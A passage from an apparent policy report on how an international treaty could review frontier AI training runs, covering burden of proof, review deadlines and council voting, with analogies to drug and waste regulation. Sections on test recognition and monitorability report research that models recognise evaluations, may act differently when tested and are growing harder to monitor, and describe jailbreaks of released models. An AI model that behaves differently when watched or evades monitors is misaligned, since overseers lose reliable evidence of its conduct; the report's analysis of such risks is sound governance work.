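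Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that the British Ministry of Defence and other authorities have considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant to replace safety cases. A reviewer who can only object, and must prove danger to do so, has to write something very like a risk case with less information than the developer has.

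### Could either side prove its case before training?

Both sides would have to forecast what the model will be able to do. Developers usually do this with scaling laws, which fit a trend to small models and extend it to a large one. These trends are fairly reliable for a model's average error in predicting text, but much less reliable for its performance on particular tasks.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) usually found no predictable trend for such tasks. Performance could jump suddenly, fall as models grew, or show no pattern. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), however, found that forecasts on the one benchmark it examined were useful as long as the largest model used to fit the trend had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. For the hypothetical run, that would be a model trained with roughly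 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which any leading developer already has. The reviewer would need the developer's records to make the same forecast.

A newer method may considerably improve predictions of a larger model's scores. Small models often score zero on a hard test, which leaves no trend to extend to larger ones. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made the tests gradually easier, either by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence each word of its answer. Small models then scored above zero, and their scores rose smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers fitted one curve relating scores to both model size and amount of help, then used it to predict how a larger model would score without help.

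Researchers used models trained with at most 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to predict how a model trained with a thousand times more compute would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 25.9%. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score, while a standard scaling law was off by 13. Across several model families and three benchmarks, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

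This is the best sign so far that a developer could carry a burden of proof about capabilities. But the three benchmarks consist of mathematics problems and exam questions with known answers, and the method as tested needs worked solutions or a stronger model. A treaty reviewer would want to know whether a model could get around its developer's controls or help someone build a biological weapon. Researchers may have no worked solution to such a task, or may not want to write one down. The main comparison also left out model families in which even the largest model scored zero, and nobody knows before a frontier run whether the new model will belong to such a family.

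Compute and data are also not enough to show whether a training run is dangerous. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that further training after the main run can bring out latent abilities, so models with similar compute can differ widely. A training plan could also mislead a reviewer, because a model can acquire dangerous skills that the plan does not mention. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills, yet according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company did not train it on security tasks. The skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

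Scher and colleagues concede that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", so they choose low thresholds. They would ban all runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, whatever the evidence about an individual run, so nobody would have to prove that one of these runs was safe or dangerous. Drafters who want to keep case-by-case review have to decide what the body should do when the evidence is inconclusive, as it is likely to be.

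#### Models that recognise tests

Much of that evidence would come from tests of the developer's earlier models, and models are getting better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models transcripts of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 89% of the time. In each family of closed models, the newest did best.

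Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not how often they think about being tested unprompted or act on it. Models may also suspect a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports AISI's comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A reviewer who searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that models were recognising tests less often.

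Test results are weaker evidence of either safety or danger when a model can recognise that it is being tested. A developer cannot rely fully on good behaviour if the model may have behaved well because it was in a test. But Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences, so an alarming test result does not prove danger either. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 often remarked on being tested, and concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

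Even a model that behaves the same way in tests and in real use can do things its testers did not expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of harmful requests that get past a model's safety training when someone rephrases them in the past tense. No set of tests can cover every such variation.

#### Models that are harder to monitor

A developer who cannot show that a model will be harmless might instead argue that staff and automated monitors would catch any misbehaviour during training. The automated monitors, often AI models themselves, review the model's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning.

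This argument is also losing strength. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests of models showed several of the properties that make monitoring possible getting weaker. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". A safety case that relied on monitoring last year's model would need new evidence for this year's.

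Once a model exists, danger is easier to prove than safety, because one successful demonstration is enough, while a proof of safety has to rule out every route to harm. Before training, there is no model to use in a demonstration. A developer repeating an earlier run with small changes might meet a high standard of proof by pointing to the earlier model's record. For a run much larger than any before it, neither side is likely to reach 95% confidence. The reviewer's confidence would then fall in the wide range where the two designs give different results, so the outcome would depend on which side the treaty had given the burden of proof.

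### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

A government can also stop a model without saying publicly what it has to prove. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide either version to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

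Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern" and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the letter is not officially public, though Bloomberg has reported its contents. Rasser considers it still unclear whether any third party had checked the technical claims.

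The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic, so her assessment was not fully independent.

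The two sides also seem to have applied different standards. Anthropic accepted that people would find some ways around its safeguards, since it believes that no developer can currently prevent this. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic wanted to judge a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would also score how many kinds of attack a jailbreak helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The government may have had other evidence it did not share. If so, the usual information problem was reversed, and the developer could not answer evidence it had not seen.

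The government ended the order in stages. On 26 June it approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both versions, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to selected US organisations with federal approval, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

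Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 had needed no approval when it came out three weeks earlier. It is unclear whether officials changed their minds about the original risk or were satisfied by the new filter. OpenAI also temporarily limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers, at the administration's request. The US advocacy group ARI, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, calls the two episodes together "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" and asks for a clearly defined procedure for restricting models.

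Rasser proposes a process that puts the burden of proof on the government. A new agency could spend 72 hours checking an urgent claim and then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent validation and issued a written decision within 30 days. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so the 30-day limit would not have ended it sooner. Rasser's graded remedies might have made more difference, because a narrow jailbreak would normally lead to a repair and monitoring while the model stayed in use.

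The proposal would be harder to apply to a training run than to an existing model. Anthropic could answer the government because its model already existed. The company tried the disputed technique on at least eight other models, and officials could test the new filter. A company whose run was stopped before it began would have only its forecasts and its older models as evidence.

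## What happens when the reviewer is slow?

A reviewer with weak evidence will want more time. Whether the extra weeks hold up the developer depends on a few timing rules.

### The clock, step by step

The trade in hazardous waste offers a working example. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has used an objection rule since 1992 for waste that crosses members' borders for recycling or other recovery. The OECD's *Decision of the Council on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Wastes* (2001) sets out the current procedure:

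1. The exporter notifies the authorities of every country concerned, including any the waste will pass through.
2. If the notification is incomplete, the authorities may ask for what is missing.
3. Within three working days of receiving the complete notification, the importing country's authority sends an acknowledgement.
4. The acknowledgement starts a 30-day period in which any of the authorities may object in writing, according to its own national law.
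5. If nobody objects, the shipment may leave once the 30 days have passed. This "tacit consent" expires after a year.

The gap in this procedure is at the third step, because the importing authority's own acknowledgement starts its review period. The procedure attaches no consequence to missing the three-working-day deadline and puts no limit on requests for missing information. The authority can therefore keep the waste where it is by not sending the acknowledgement, even though its silence afterwards would let the waste leave. An AI treaty could avoid this by starting the review period automatically, for example ten days after filing, unless the reviewer has listed in writing what the file lacks.

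Questions during the review raise a similar problem. Suppose the company with the 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run files on 1 March under an objection-only treaty with a 60-day period. The body asks a question after 55 days, and the company takes ten days to answer. If each answer restarts the period and the body asks a second question on the same schedule, the review ends after 55 + 10 + 55 + 10 + 60 = 190 days, on 7 September instead of 30 April. The company has then waited more than six months for what amounts to permission, even though the body never objected or even voted.

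If questions only pause the clock, the same two questions add just the 20 days the company took to answer, and the period ends on 20 May. The company has a reason to answer quickly. But somebody still has to decide whether an answer is good enough to start the clock again, and if the reviewer alone decides, it can keep the clock stopped.

Extensions need limits too. The OECD allows them only for shipments to facilities that the importing country has approved in advance. For these shipments, the other countries concerned have seven working days to object. Only the exporting country may take longer, and only in exceptional cases, to get information that its national law requires. Even then, it has at most 30 days from the acknowledgement. *Article IV*, the book's draft treaty, allows extensions for any reason and of any length.

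Under deemed approval, which treats a missed deadline as approval, a run can start when the reviewer is slow, just as it can under objection-only review. The company may even be better off than under an objection rule, because it can tell customers, insurers and courts that its run has approval, rather than only that nobody objected.

### Six filings a month, four reviews

Suppose developers file six training runs a month and the reviewer can finish four. Six a month is 72 filings a year, which would require setting the review threshold below the frontier.

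Under affirmative approval, the backlog grows by two files a month. After a year, 24 files are waiting, and the reviewer has six months of work to finish before it reaches the next company's file.

Under deemed approval, no file waits longer than the review period. If that period is 60 days, the reviewer can hide the shortage for a few months by letting files wait. Once the queue is two months long, two runs a month start without being examined, which is a third of those filed.

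The table shows what happens if the reviewer hires more staff at the start of the second year.

| Reviews a month from the second year | Affirmative approval: backlog and wait after two years | Deemed approval: runs that start unexamined in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 files, 12 months | 24 |
| 6 | 24 files, 4 months | None |
| 8 | None | None |

Hiring enough people for six reviews a month stops runs from going through unexamined under deemed approval, but under affirmative approval it only stops the queue from growing, and the reviewer needs spare capacity to clear the backlog. Once the backlog is cleared, though, an affirmative-approval system has examined every run. A deemed-approval system has already let some models through unexamined, and hiring more staff afterwards does not undo that. Real filings would also arrive unevenly, so a reviewer with capacity for exactly six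 would still fall behind in a busy month.

The harm from unexamined runs depends on which runs they are. If six of the year's 72 runs are dangerous and the reviewer picks files at random, about two of the six would start unexamined in a typical year. A reviewer who could spot the risky files early might add very little risk by letting the rest start unexamined. But developers would learn what kind of file the reviewer skips, and could write their own files to look like that kind.

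Deemed approval also rewards developers for filing more. If they filed twelve runs a month instead of six, the reviewer would miss the deadline on eight instead of two. Under an approval rule, extra filings lengthen the queue for everyone, though a company that already has its permit might not mind delaying its rivals. A filing fee or a limit on open files per company would discourage extra filings under either rule.

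#### Who wants a faster reviewer?

Under affirmative approval, a slow reviewer holds companies up, so they have a reason to want it well staffed. For example, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1992 US law as a bargain in which drug makers paid fees for extra reviewers and expected quicker approvals in return. Staff at the drug centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though that period includes some years before the fees.

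Deemed approval weakens that incentive, because a company gets its permission even if nobody reads its file. OpenAI's deadline rule for releases has the same drawback. The reviewer's managers might still ask for more staff, because they would look bad if a run they had never examined caused harm, but the industry would have little reason to support the request.

The two rules also give officials different incentives. Under an approval rule, an official who is unsure can wait. A mistaken approval may become a scandal, while few people notice the benefits lost when a model is never trained. Under an objection rule, waiting lets the run start, so an official who is short of time may object to be safe or declare the file incomplete. A low standard of proof would make it easier to object, and a long list of required documents would leave almost any file incomplete.

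### What deadlines did to US drug review

A reviewer can also be penalised for missing a deadline without the application being approved automatically. The FDA has to approve a new drug before the maker can sell it, even if the agency misses its deadline. The 1992 law and its successors gave the agency six months to review "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months, later cut to ten, for others. The FDA was supposed to finish nine in ten reviews on time. If it failed, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

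The average FDA drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* suggesting that this speed led to more safety problems. Of the drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The rate for drugs approved at other times was 3%.

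The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new rates as 15% of 88 drugs near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. The correction lowered the ratio between the rates from nearly 5:1 to 3:1, and the percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records were missing a "whole bunch" too. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, published a letter in reply, and the agency said it had not yet had a chance to review the new analysis.

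The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues used more data, covering the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Among priority drugs with a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak. When the deadline for other drugs moved from 12 months to ten, their peak moved to the tenth month, which is hard to explain by differences in the drugs themselves.

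Carpenter and colleagues then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. They suspect that late stages of the review, such as consulting outside experts and working out what the label should warn about, suffered most.

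Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) reached different conclusions about safety in a *JAMA* study, which katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* summarises. They followed 222 drugs and biological treatments approved between 2001 and 2010, and those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems. But drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the usual rate, so speed alone cannot be the cause. Perhaps the FDA finishes easy cases early, so the drugs left near the deadline are riskier to begin with. That would not fully explain Carpenter's results, because the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably hard cases too.

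FDA officials, including Nardinelli, found no deadline effect. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), they studied 219 drugs and concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen the later problems. One factor they tested was how close the approval came to the goal date, according to Mezher (2017) in *FDA Officials*. However, only 11 of the drugs left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Downing and colleagues had 123 safety events to work with, though nearly half were FDA safety communications, a milder measure.

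The bunching of decisions is therefore well established. It probably causes harm, but how much is uncertain. Abolishing formal deadlines might not stop the bunching. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.6% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for other months. No regulator they knew of had a formal year-end target. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported adverse effects, including deaths, even after the researchers adjusted for disease type and other differences.

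Cohen and colleagues think officials were hurrying to finish pending work, and suggest that the rush favours approval because everyone can count approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear. They also accept that if regulators are generally too cautious, hurried approvals could do more good than harm.

A reviewer of AI training runs with a 60-day limit would probably make many of its decisions in the last week. It is less clear whether those decisions would be approvals or objections. The FDA had to act to close a file, and approval was often the popular choice. Under deemed approval, a hurried official can close a file by doing nothing, so the last-week decisions might be mostly objections.

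### Two rules for hazardous waste

The OECD's objection rule operates alongside the stricter Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty that had 188 parties in 2022. The convention forbids exporters to ship hazardous waste until every state concerned has consented in writing. The importing state must reply but has no deadline, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2022). The OECD rule also covers trade with the United States, which is not a party to the convention (OECD, 2024).

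| | Basel Convention | OECD, ordinary procedure | OECD, pre-approved facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the importing country to decide | No limit | 30 days | It has already agreed |
| Effect of its silence | The waste may not leave | The waste may leave | No further answer needed |
| Kinds of operation covered | Disposal and recovery | Recovery only | Recovery only |

The Basel rule has caused delays. The Commission's proposal mentions "delays and problems" that states have had in handling notifications. Russia suggested giving importing states 30 days to respond, but the Commission advised the EU not to support the change. Three-quarters of the parties, about 141 states, would have had to ratify the amendment, and it would have bound only those that did. The only earlier amendment to the treaty's main text took from 1995 to 2019 to enter into force. EU countries already had a 30-day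 limit under their own law, so they would have gained little.

Russia's amendment might not have helped an exporter much even if the parties had adopted it. As the Commission describes it, the amendment set a time limit for the reply but still required written consent. A state that missed the limit would have broken the treaty, but the exporter would still have had to wait for consent before shipping the waste. The same problem arises with any deadline if the drafters don't also say whether silence counts as consent. They should decide this before states ratify, since changing it later could take decades.

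In June 2022 the parties to the Basel Convention decided to look for improvements that might not require amending the treaty, and recognised that developing countries face growing difficulties with the procedure, according to the convention's *Call for information* (2022). The work has been slow. At a later conference the parties kept a small working group going and, in a decision, asked for a report on further options. The treaty's larger working group was still reviewing options at its next meeting, IISD reports.

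Meanwhile, the caseload has grown since January 2025, when the written-consent rule began to apply to all international shipments of electronic waste. ICM's *Headaches over pre-notification* reports that recyclers at an industry congress that month feared too much paperwork and too little enforcement, with small countries and islands suffering most. Recyclers have a commercial interest in lighter rules, and the change was only weeks old. But if they are right about enforcement, exporters who follow the procedure face delays that others avoid by shipping without asking for consent.

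The main evidence for the OECD rule is that members have kept it. In 2001 they revised it to bring it closer to the Basel Convention, but deliberately kept the time limits and tacit consent. Both still appear in the OECD's *Guidance Manual for the Control of Transboundary Movements of Recoverable Wastes* (2025). Governments would probably have dropped tacit consent if it had caused frequent scandals. But this is weak evidence of safety, because it does not show how many shipments went ahead by tacit consent when an official who read the file would have stopped them.

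Other safeguards also support the OECD rule. The waste must go to a facility that may legally operate in the importing country, under a written contract. If the shipment goes wrong and nobody can arrange safe recovery elsewhere, the exporting country must take the waste back, normally within 90 days. An AI treaty could require contracts and approved data centres, but it could not guarantee that a model can be taken back. Even if a government ordered a company to delete a model, it could not recover a copy that thieves had already taken.

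### Other remedies for delay

The OECD's advance approval of waste facilities may be the easiest part to borrow. The European Commission wanted to add it to the Basel system too. An AI reviewer could inspect a data centre's security once and skip that check in later reviews for the same site, unless something changed. This would save the AI reviewer less time than it saves waste officials, because a data centre that was safe for last year's model may be a more tempting target when it holds this year's.

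An appeal can help a company whose file has been forgotten. It works best if the company can bring the appeal itself and the appeal body can order a decision by a fixed date. Letting the appeal body approve the run would be riskier, since it would know less than the reviewer who had not finished. Appeals don't fix a general shortage of staff. In the queue example, every company could prove delay, and moving one file forward would push the others back.

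Refunding fees when a review is late penalizes the reviewer, but it also takes away money the reviewer needs to become faster. Carpenter and colleagues make the same point about cutting a slow agency's budget. In 2008 drug makers' fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs, so losing a large share of them would have left it with far fewer reviewers. A single refund at the deadline would have another weakness. The FDA data suggest that once a file is late, the reviewer has less reason to hurry. A refund that grew each week would keep up the pressure, but it would hardly compensate an AI developer for the delay. If chip time cost $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost about $4.8 million a day.

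Under referral upward, a late file goes automatically to a senior panel. This would help if junior officials were avoiding a hard decision, because someone with more authority would have to make it. It would also show the members of the body how often their staff ran late. But in the queue example, the panel would receive two half-reviewed files a month. Without its own experts, it would have to approve them on trust or refuse them out of caution. If it also had no deadline, files could be delayed there too.

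Provisional permission lets the company begin while the review continues. The hypothetical company might start on day 61, but only train up to the hold point at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which it would reach after about 29 days. This would give the reviewer another month without leaving the chips idle. The treaty would have to require training to stop at the hold point if the reviewer had still not answered. Otherwise the permission would amount to deemed approval after a short delay. At the hold point, the company would have used almost a third of the planned compute, which would add to the pressure to approve. Provisional permission is therefore safest when the open questions concern what the model will be able to do late in training. If the reviewer doubts that the company can protect the parameters, the company should not start until the reviewer has answered.

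Cohen and colleagues suggest a related remedy for drugs, in which some of those approved in a busy period would go into a "holding tank" for a second review before final permission. A reviewer of AI training runs could likewise recheck runs it had approved in a crowded month before they reached the hold point. But it would need a quieter month in which staff could do the second review, and a reviewer that can finish only four files out of six would never have one.

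## What happens when the reviewer is divided?

If the council's members have all read the file and still disagree, the outcome depends on how many votes the council needs and whether it needs them to allow the training run or to block it. More staff and longer deadlines help a reviewer that has not finished reading, but they do little to resolve this kind of disagreement.

### Fifteen members, ten votes

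If a council of fifteen needs ten votes to act, any six members can prevent it from acting. Under objection-only review, those six can let a run proceed even if the other nine think it is dangerous. Under affirmative approval, they can block a run even if the other nine think it is safe.

If a council has *n* members and needs *k* votes to act, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop it from acting. The table applies this to a council of fifteen in which everyone votes for or against the run. There are 16 possible splits, from 15–0 to 0–15.

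| Votes needed to act | Fewest opponents who can stop a run under objection-only review | Fewest opponents who can stop it under affirmative approval | Splits on which the designs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | None |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 of 16 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 8 of 16 |
| 15 | 15 | 1 | 14 of 16 |

With a simple majority, the default makes no difference as long as everyone votes. In the first example, the council split seven to seven, and the two designs gave different results only because the fifteenth member abstained. The default matters more as the required majority grows.

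A treaty can also set the number of votes required separately for each design. A rule that six objections stop a run has the same effect as a rule that a run needs ten approvals, again provided that everyone votes. Once drafters agree how many opponents should be able to stop a run, they only have to decide what happens when members abstain or stay away.

Abstentions can decide a case, because they help the run under an objection rule and hurt it under an approval rule. If a 15-member council needs ten votes to approve a run, and eight members favour it, two oppose it and five abstain, approval fails by two votes. If the council instead needs ten votes to object, and nine members oppose the run and six abstain, the objection fails by one vote and the run starts although no member supported it. Requiring two-thirds of the votes cast, instead of ten votes, would reverse both results. But a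 few members could then decide for the whole council at a poorly attended meeting.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses two voting rules. If the conference of all member states cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, it decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. The smaller Executive Council normally needs two-thirds of all its members.

#### When one objection is enough

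If any single member may object, one member can block a run that the other fourteen support. For any run that a member contests, objection-only review is therefore equivalent to requiring unanimous approval.

The two rules still differ when no member contests a run. Under the single-objector rule, a member who never opens the file does not delay the company, whereas unanimous approval would require that member to vote yes. A single objector also has to act before the deadline and can be required to give reasons.

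If one objection were enough to block a run, and each of fifteen members independently objected to one run in twenty, 54% of runs would be blocked. Requiring two objections would cut that to 17%. In practice, members would tend to object to the same worrying runs, which would lower the 54% figure. But a member might also object to a harmless run to win a concession on something else, much as any member of the UN committee on Iraq sanctions could hold up a contract.

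#### Why powerful states want a blocking share

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the same arithmetic for AI chips that would enforce international rules themselves. States could update the rules by *k* of *n* votes, and some might have more votes than others. The paper warns that other states could collude against a major state that lacks the votes to block an update. They might slow down the type of chip or model it relies on, because of a political quarrel or to force it to share its technology.

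The paper says a state can block a decision with *n* − *k* votes, but it would need *n* − *k* + 1. If ten of fifteen votes are needed, a state holding five could still lose to the other ten. According to the paper, major states are likely to negotiate for a veto in practice, though it also notes that some people would want a supermajority to be able to overrule a single state, to prevent a concentration of power.

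A state with a blocking share of the votes can stop a rival's training runs if each run needs approval, or protect its own if runs go ahead unless the body objects. The United States and China would probably want to be able to do both.

### Starts and pauses under the MIRI draft

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to giving them both. Its Executive Council begins with only those two countries, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council's decisions as unanimous. If the members cannot agree on a change, the council does not adopt it. Each member can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the expert staff that would monitor AI training.

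Either country can block the start of a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because each country's inspector must approve the run in writing. A council member could veto the technical body's refusal of a run, but the run still could not start without both inspectors' approval.

The draft allows the council to grow, but a new member would not get the same powers as the first two. If France joined, it would gain a veto over the technical body, but the training article would still name only American and Chinese inspectors, so France would have no clear power to block an ordinary run. It could block a special exemption for a run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because the technical body grants those exemptions and any council member can veto them.

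#### Could a state veto a pause of its own run?

On the most natural reading, a council member could veto an order to pause one of its own companies' training runs. An order to pause is a decision by the technical body, each council member may veto the body's decisions, and no clause in the draft excludes a state from matters concerning its own companies. If the body ordered a pause at a data centre in Texas, the United States could cancel the order. Scher and colleagues' commentary supports this reading, since it says the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member."

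The one argument against it is that another clause gives the council a veto over the technical body's "recommendations", and a pause order is more than a recommendation. But the clause on decisions is broader and appears under the heading on how the council decides, so a state that wanted to keep training would have the better case.

The same reading creates a bad incentive, because a council member could also veto a decision to lift a pause. If the United States let a pause stand while experts investigated, China might later veto the decision to lift it. That risk would give the United States a reason to veto the pause at once, even if it thought the experts' concern was reasonable. The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so perhaps the United States could also cancel the pause later by vetoing it, but the text does not settle which veto would win.

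Countries outside the council have no such protection. India could not veto a pause on an Indian company's training run, though it could ask the United States or China to veto it.

#### What the other country could do

China could raise a concern about the vetoed pause. The United States would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. After that, China could take the matter to the council. But the council would need consensus to find a violation, so the United States, as a member, could block the finding.

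A challenge inspection, which examines a suspected site at another state's request, also needs the council's consensus. The United States could therefore block one on its own territory. Even if it agreed to one, the inspectors would still need its approval.

As a last resort, the draft lets a state act without the council's permission. A state with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The council reviews them afterwards. Fear of such an action might make a government more reluctant to veto a pause. But if the veto was lawful and the run stayed below the compute limits, China would have to justify an attack by arguing that the run broke the agreement's general ban on activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, and the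 other country would dispute that reading.

The same veto would do much more damage in a treaty that, unlike this draft, generally allowed frontier runs.

Excluding the home state from votes about its own runs works badly in a council of two, because China alone would decide about American runs and the United States alone about Chinese ones. A larger council could exclude the home state and still have several members left to decide. Another option is to let a pause stand for a fixed period, say 14 days, even if members object. That would give the experts time to examine the model without letting either rival stop the run indefinitely.

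### Two inspection votes

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the convention's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

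The council has 41 members, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020), so 31 have to vote against an inspection to stop it. The state requesting the inspection and the state facing it cannot take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, 31 of the remaining 39 members must vote against, so nine members can save the inspection by abstaining or being absent.

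The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature three years after the chemical treaty, does the opposite and requires its council to approve an inspection before it can proceed. A US government analysis of the test-ban treaty's *Article IV* describes a long argument over this rule. Supporters of a "red-light" process wanted inspections to proceed unless the council voted against them. Supporters of a "green-light" process wanted the council to vote in favour first, and some wanted to require a two-thirds majority. The negotiators settled on 30 votes in favour from a council of 51.

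| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that decide | 31 of 41 against, to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 in favour, to allow one |
| Time to vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If the council is evenly split | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Position of the two states concerned | They take no part in the decision | They may join the discussion without voting |

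The chemical treaty's default resembles objection-only review, but it favours scrutiny because it lets an inspection, which is a check on possible wrongdoing, go ahead. A training run is the activity that needs checking, so the nearest equivalent in an AI treaty would be a rule that lets the experts pause a run unless three-quarters of the council objects.

#### Different votes for different stages

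The test-ban treaty does not keep its green-light rule for the whole inspection. The text published by the CTBTO has four more votes:

- **Continuing after the first stage:** the inspectors report within 25 days of the council's approval. They may then continue unless 26 members vote to stop them within 72 hours.
- **Drilling for samples:** 26 members must vote in favour.
- **Extending the inspection beyond 60 days:** 26 members must vote in favour, and the extension can last at most 70 days.
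- **Ending it early on the inspectors' advice:** the inspection ends unless 34 members vote to keep it going.

This makes an inspection hard to start and fairly easy to continue, while the most intrusive steps need a new vote. An AI treaty could also vary its default from one stage to the next. But copying this sequence for training runs would put the strictest vote at the start, when nobody has seen the model, and the easiest at a later hold point, when the model is more capable and the evidence is better. Drafters who worry more about capabilities that emerge late in training than about theft might reverse the order, letting a run start unless the council objects and requiring a vote in favour at the hold point.

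#### What the inspection treaties can show

Neither vote has been tested in practice. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it have not done so, and therefore no council exists to vote. The chemical treaty has been in force since 1997, but no state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025.

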